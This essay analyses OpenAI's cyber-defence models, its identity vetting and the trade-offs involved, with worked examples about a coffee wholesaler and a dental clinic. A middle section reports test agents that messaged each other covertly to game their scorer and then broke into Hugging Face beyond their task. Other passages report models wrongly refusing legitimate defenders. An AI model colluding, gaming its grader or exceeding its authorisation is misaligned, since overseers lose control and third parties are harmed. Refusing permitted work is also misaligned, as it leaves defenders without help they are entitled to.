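OpenAI claims that defenders have two structural advantages. It says they can let AI agents read their organization's code directly, and they can use the newest models while attackers are limited to older ones.

The coffee wholesaler has the first advantage. Its billing program runs at night on its own server, and Codex can read the code that lets a café order −5 sacks, while an outsider can't. Secrecy does less to hide the invoice flaw, because a café owner can find it without the code by changing a digit in a web address.

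The dental clinic barely has this advantage, because its booking component is open source. Attackers can download the same files as the maintainers and use a model to search them for flaws. This is the usual situation, since OpenAI cites an estimate that open source underpins 70% to 90% of modern software. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Exploiting it takes the skill that ExploitGym tests, and GPT-5.5-Cyber's largest improvement in June was on that test.

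Getting the best model first does help defenders of open-source software. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could have combined to escape one of its protective barriers. The researchers reported the flaws privately, and Google issued a fix. OpenAI also listed more than 400 flaws in an operating system's kernel that could give an intruder more control, at least five flaws in a mobile operating system, and three critical ones in a database. In August it was still working with the makers to disclose and repair these. If an attacker's model is four months behind, the makers have those four months to repair the flaws.

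Defenders also have a harder job than attackers, since they have to close most of the ways in and an attacker needs only one. Suppose the wholesaler's systems contain 20 flaws that would each let someone in, and an attacker has the same chance, *p*, of finding any of them. With *n* flaws left, the chance that the attacker finds at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Flaws left | Attacker finds each with a 10% chance | Attacker finds each with a 30% chance |
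|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 4 | 34% | 76% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% |

Fixing 16 of the 20 flaws cuts the risk from 88% to 34% if the attacker's tools stay the same. If a better model triples the attacker's chance of finding each flaw, the risk rises back to 76%, and the wholesaler has to fix 19 of the 20 to get it near 34% again. Real break-ins often need several flaws in a row, and a defender may notice the intruder halfway, so the true risk is lower. But the example shows why a tool that helps both sides equally can leave defenders worse off unless they use it thoroughly.

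The best reply is that defenders should win in the long run if developers stop adding flaws, because repaired flaws stay repaired and attackers have to keep finding new ones. OpenAI's Greg Brockman wrote in August that the company was starting to train models to write far more secure code than people do. He also expected models' skill at mathematical proof to help verify that software is secure. AI has since proved some famous open problems in mathematics, which makes the second idea more plausible than it would have seemed a year earlier, but neither idea helps with the old code that the clinic runs today.

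### Whom the checks let in, and whom they keep out

OpenAI's identity checks covered the permissive models but not the Codex Security plugin, so an attacker could have used the plugin to scan the clinic's booking component. The ordinary filters on GPT-5.5 would then have made it hard to turn the finding into a working exploit.

When OpenAI screens applicants for the permissive models, it can mistakenly admit an attacker or refuse a defender. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are attackers. A check that stops 95% of attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of defenders lets in 5 attackers and turns away 495 defenders. A stricter check that stops 99% of attackers but rejects 20% of defenders lets in 1 attacker and turns away 1,980 defenders. Whether the stricter check is better depends on how much harm the four additional attackers would have done and what the 1,485 additional rejected defenders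 would have fixed.

Identity checks also reveal little about a person's intentions. A verified employee of a security firm can misuse the model, and so can someone who steals the employee's account. OpenAI's April plan therefore relied heavily on monitoring after approval, which includes comparing suspicious activity with intelligence about known criminals and stolen accounts.

Outsiders don't know how often OpenAI's monitoring catches anyone. The company's June, August and September announcements contain no count of approved users whom it investigated, suspended or banned. In the August post, OpenAI conceded that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", but argued that access for defenders was worth them. Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether the checks work well or whether OpenAI has not caught the people who got through.

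There is better evidence of the opposite mistake, refusing legitimate defenders. Axios reported high refusal rates among defenders, and these continued after approval because a model can still refuse a user the company has approved. Security researchers told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests even though they had passed the strictest checks.

The clearest case of AI safeguards wrongly blocking a defender involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In July, an AI-driven intruder broke into part of its systems. Hugging Face wanted models to read the log of the intruder's more than 17,000 actions, work out what it had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried leading models from commercial providers, which it didn't name. Their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of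 attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish the investigator from the attacker.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and completed an analysis in hours that would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the log never left its systems. The company said this was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models, but it advised having a model that can run locally chosen and tested before an emergency. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, gave the same advice and added that a procedure for requesting an exception is no substitute for a model someone has already tested.

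Hugging Face did not say whether it had applied for a scheme like Trusted Access for Cyber. Prior approval might have prevented the refusals, since helping investigators is one of the scheme's purposes. But a company often discovers that it needs such a model only when it is already under attack, and if it has to apply then, the approval will come late.

The episode also complicates the case for strict vetting. Hugging Face lost time but found a Chinese model it could use during the same investigation, and a criminal whom OpenAI turns away can use that model too. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out that a US ban on Chinese models, which some favour because of the risk of hidden backdoors, would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused it.

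### The break-in by OpenAI's own agents

When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know who had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack during a pre-release test, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

OpenAI later let outside researchers study what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. Some had impossible tasks because the flaw they were told to use could not produce an exploit. Many of these agents looked for a way to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal service.

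About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They shared ideas for fooling the program that scored them, and some assigned work to others. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face, though many recognised that it was outside their task. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked and cared less about stealing the answers.

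The damage seems to have been limited. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. METR's account has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and gave OpenAI the right to remove confidential details.

The incident is strong evidence that mid-2026 models could break into a real company without a person directing them. Before July, most evidence of this had come from simulations without active defenders. The incident therefore supports OpenAI's warning about what criminals will be able to do once they have equivalent models.

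The attack is much weaker evidence about vetted defenders. No approved customer misused anything, and the agents were running in a test that rewarded exploits, at a scale few customers could afford. OpenAI did not name GPT-5.5-Cyber among the models involved, and it said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had no part in the attack.

But the incident shows that identity checks don't prevent every attack. OpenAI would have passed any check of its identity and purpose, yet its agents attacked another company. An approved security firm could have the same kind of accident on a smaller scale. It might ask an agent to test the wholesaler's website, and the agent might go on to break into the systems of the company that processes the wholesaler's card payments. Vetting the firm wouldn't prevent this, but isolating the agent, limiting what it may do and having someone watch it would help.

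OpenAI's August rules moved in that direction, though most of the precautions were only recommendations. The company urged Daybreak customers to stop running Codex with full access to a machine and use a mode that reviews risky actions before they run. It also told them to keep such work away from live systems and the open internet, and specify which systems an agent may access.

Brockman drew a different lesson in *The Defender's Window*, calling the incident "a watershed moment for cybersecurity" because it showed what an ordinary attacker might be able to do within months. He expected an open-weight model due at the end of August to make matters considerably worse. He advised other organisations to give their security teams an AI agent immediately, without waiting for a company-wide rollout, and to start with internet-facing systems. He said they should then work through their backlogs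 and let the agent fix what it confirms, with people reviewing the important changes. He also told them to get approval for OpenAI's less restricted models before they needed to investigate a break-in, which addresses part of Hugging Face's complaint.

He offered his personal website as an example. ChatGPT found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, including settings that let other people forge email from his address, and fixed them over the next hour. He thought many of the 13 were probably not exploitable on their own. The example shows how little time and effort a competent check now takes for someone who controls the whole system and has no customers to disrupt. As part of the repair, ChatGPT moved his site to a different hosting service, a change few hospitals could allow during working hours.

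Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* noted that the ten-step plan included buying more AI, and that OpenAI was giving this advice just after accidentally attacking Hugging Face. It conceded that Brockman might be right about AI attackers outpacing human defenders. Brockman told readers to consider competitors' tools as well as OpenAI's. His argument for using AI in defence holds up reasonably well, since Hugging Face used AI to detect and analyse the attack. The incident is weaker support for giving more people the most permissive models, because OpenAI could have prevented it most directly by containing its own agents better.

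### Who can act in time

A head start helps defenders only if they have the capacity to use it. For its own clean-up in the summer, for example, OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people, covered over 100 service areas, and told staff to put the work ahead of everything except critical business operations. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Codex wrote all the patches, but people still had to find out which team owned each system, correct the model's severity ratings and review the results.

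OpenAI later rolled back 0.53% of the fixes. This rate is low, and few figures of this kind are published. But it mostly counts patches that visibly broke something, because nobody has a reason to remove a patch if they don't notice that it left a flaw open.

The dental clinic has no security staff, and the wholesaler may have one engineer. The price of the model is the smaller problem for them, because a security engineer who understands the results costs far more. In the Vals test, a simulated attack cost $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek. On one Vals AI leaderboard, an open-weight DeepSeek model scored slightly higher than Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for most approved defenders, at a listed cost of $0.11 compared with $3.97. The August open letter on cyber defence, which OpenAI published, recommends cheaper models for broad coverage and the most capable ones for the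 hardest problems.

OpenAI's later changes suggest that it found the June terms too narrow. It reduced refusals for approved users in August, seven weeks after the June release, and also let partner firms use its specialised models for customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) stated the reason: "Too many defenders still lack access". The company loosened limits on what approved users could do but tightened login requirements, so it evidently saw wrongly refusing defenders as the more pressing mistake, and stolen accounts as a risk it could reduce.

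In September, Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) noted that critical services had long lacked the budget, staff and time for good security. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) described the $1 billion offer and placed water systems, electricity operators and local governments among the first in line for it.

Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Announced $1B in Defensive Tools for Water Utilities*, described the sum as product credits and subsidised access. OpenAI also included training and technical support in its announcement but didn't specify how much of the $1 billion goes to each. If 10,000 organisations shared the whole sum equally, each would get $100,000. That much cash might pay an engineer at a small utility for a year. The same amount in credits would buy an enormous number of scans, but the utility would still need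 staff to read the results.

OpenAI seems to recognise this. It began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies, to train an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders and help them in person. Earlier, after attacks on US water systems, it offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with access and technical help. OpenAI reported that teams used this support to review code, write patches and confirm fixes while water service continued. It did not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

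There are few figures on uptake. By 3 September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. That is many more than the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing in June, but at most about 1% of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thought would need such tools. OpenAI gave cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement as examples, but did not say how many of the 2,000 were small. A meeting for utilities that week drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia, who together serve more than half of the US population. Their attendance shows interest, but not whether they have patched their control systems.

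Most small organisations will never scan code, because they don't write any. Wider access helps them when their suppliers use it to find and fix flaws, but the benefit depends on how quickly the corrected version is installed. The 55-day average for serious flaws in the IBM and Red Hat report is shorter than a four-month head start, but half of the flaws in third-party components stayed open for nearly a year.

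More patches can temporarily increase the danger for organisations that are slowest to install them. Suppose AI helps the booking component's maintainers fix ten old flaws in March. Clinics that update within a week are safer, but a clinic that updates twice a year runs the old software for an average of three more months, with ten flaws that anyone can now look up in the public code. Leaving the flaws unfixed would not have been safe either, because attackers might have found some of them anyway. If the supplier hosts the booking system, it can install the fixes for every clinic on the same day. Otherwise the clinic needs automatic updates, or a security firm that blocks the known attacks until somebody installs the patch.
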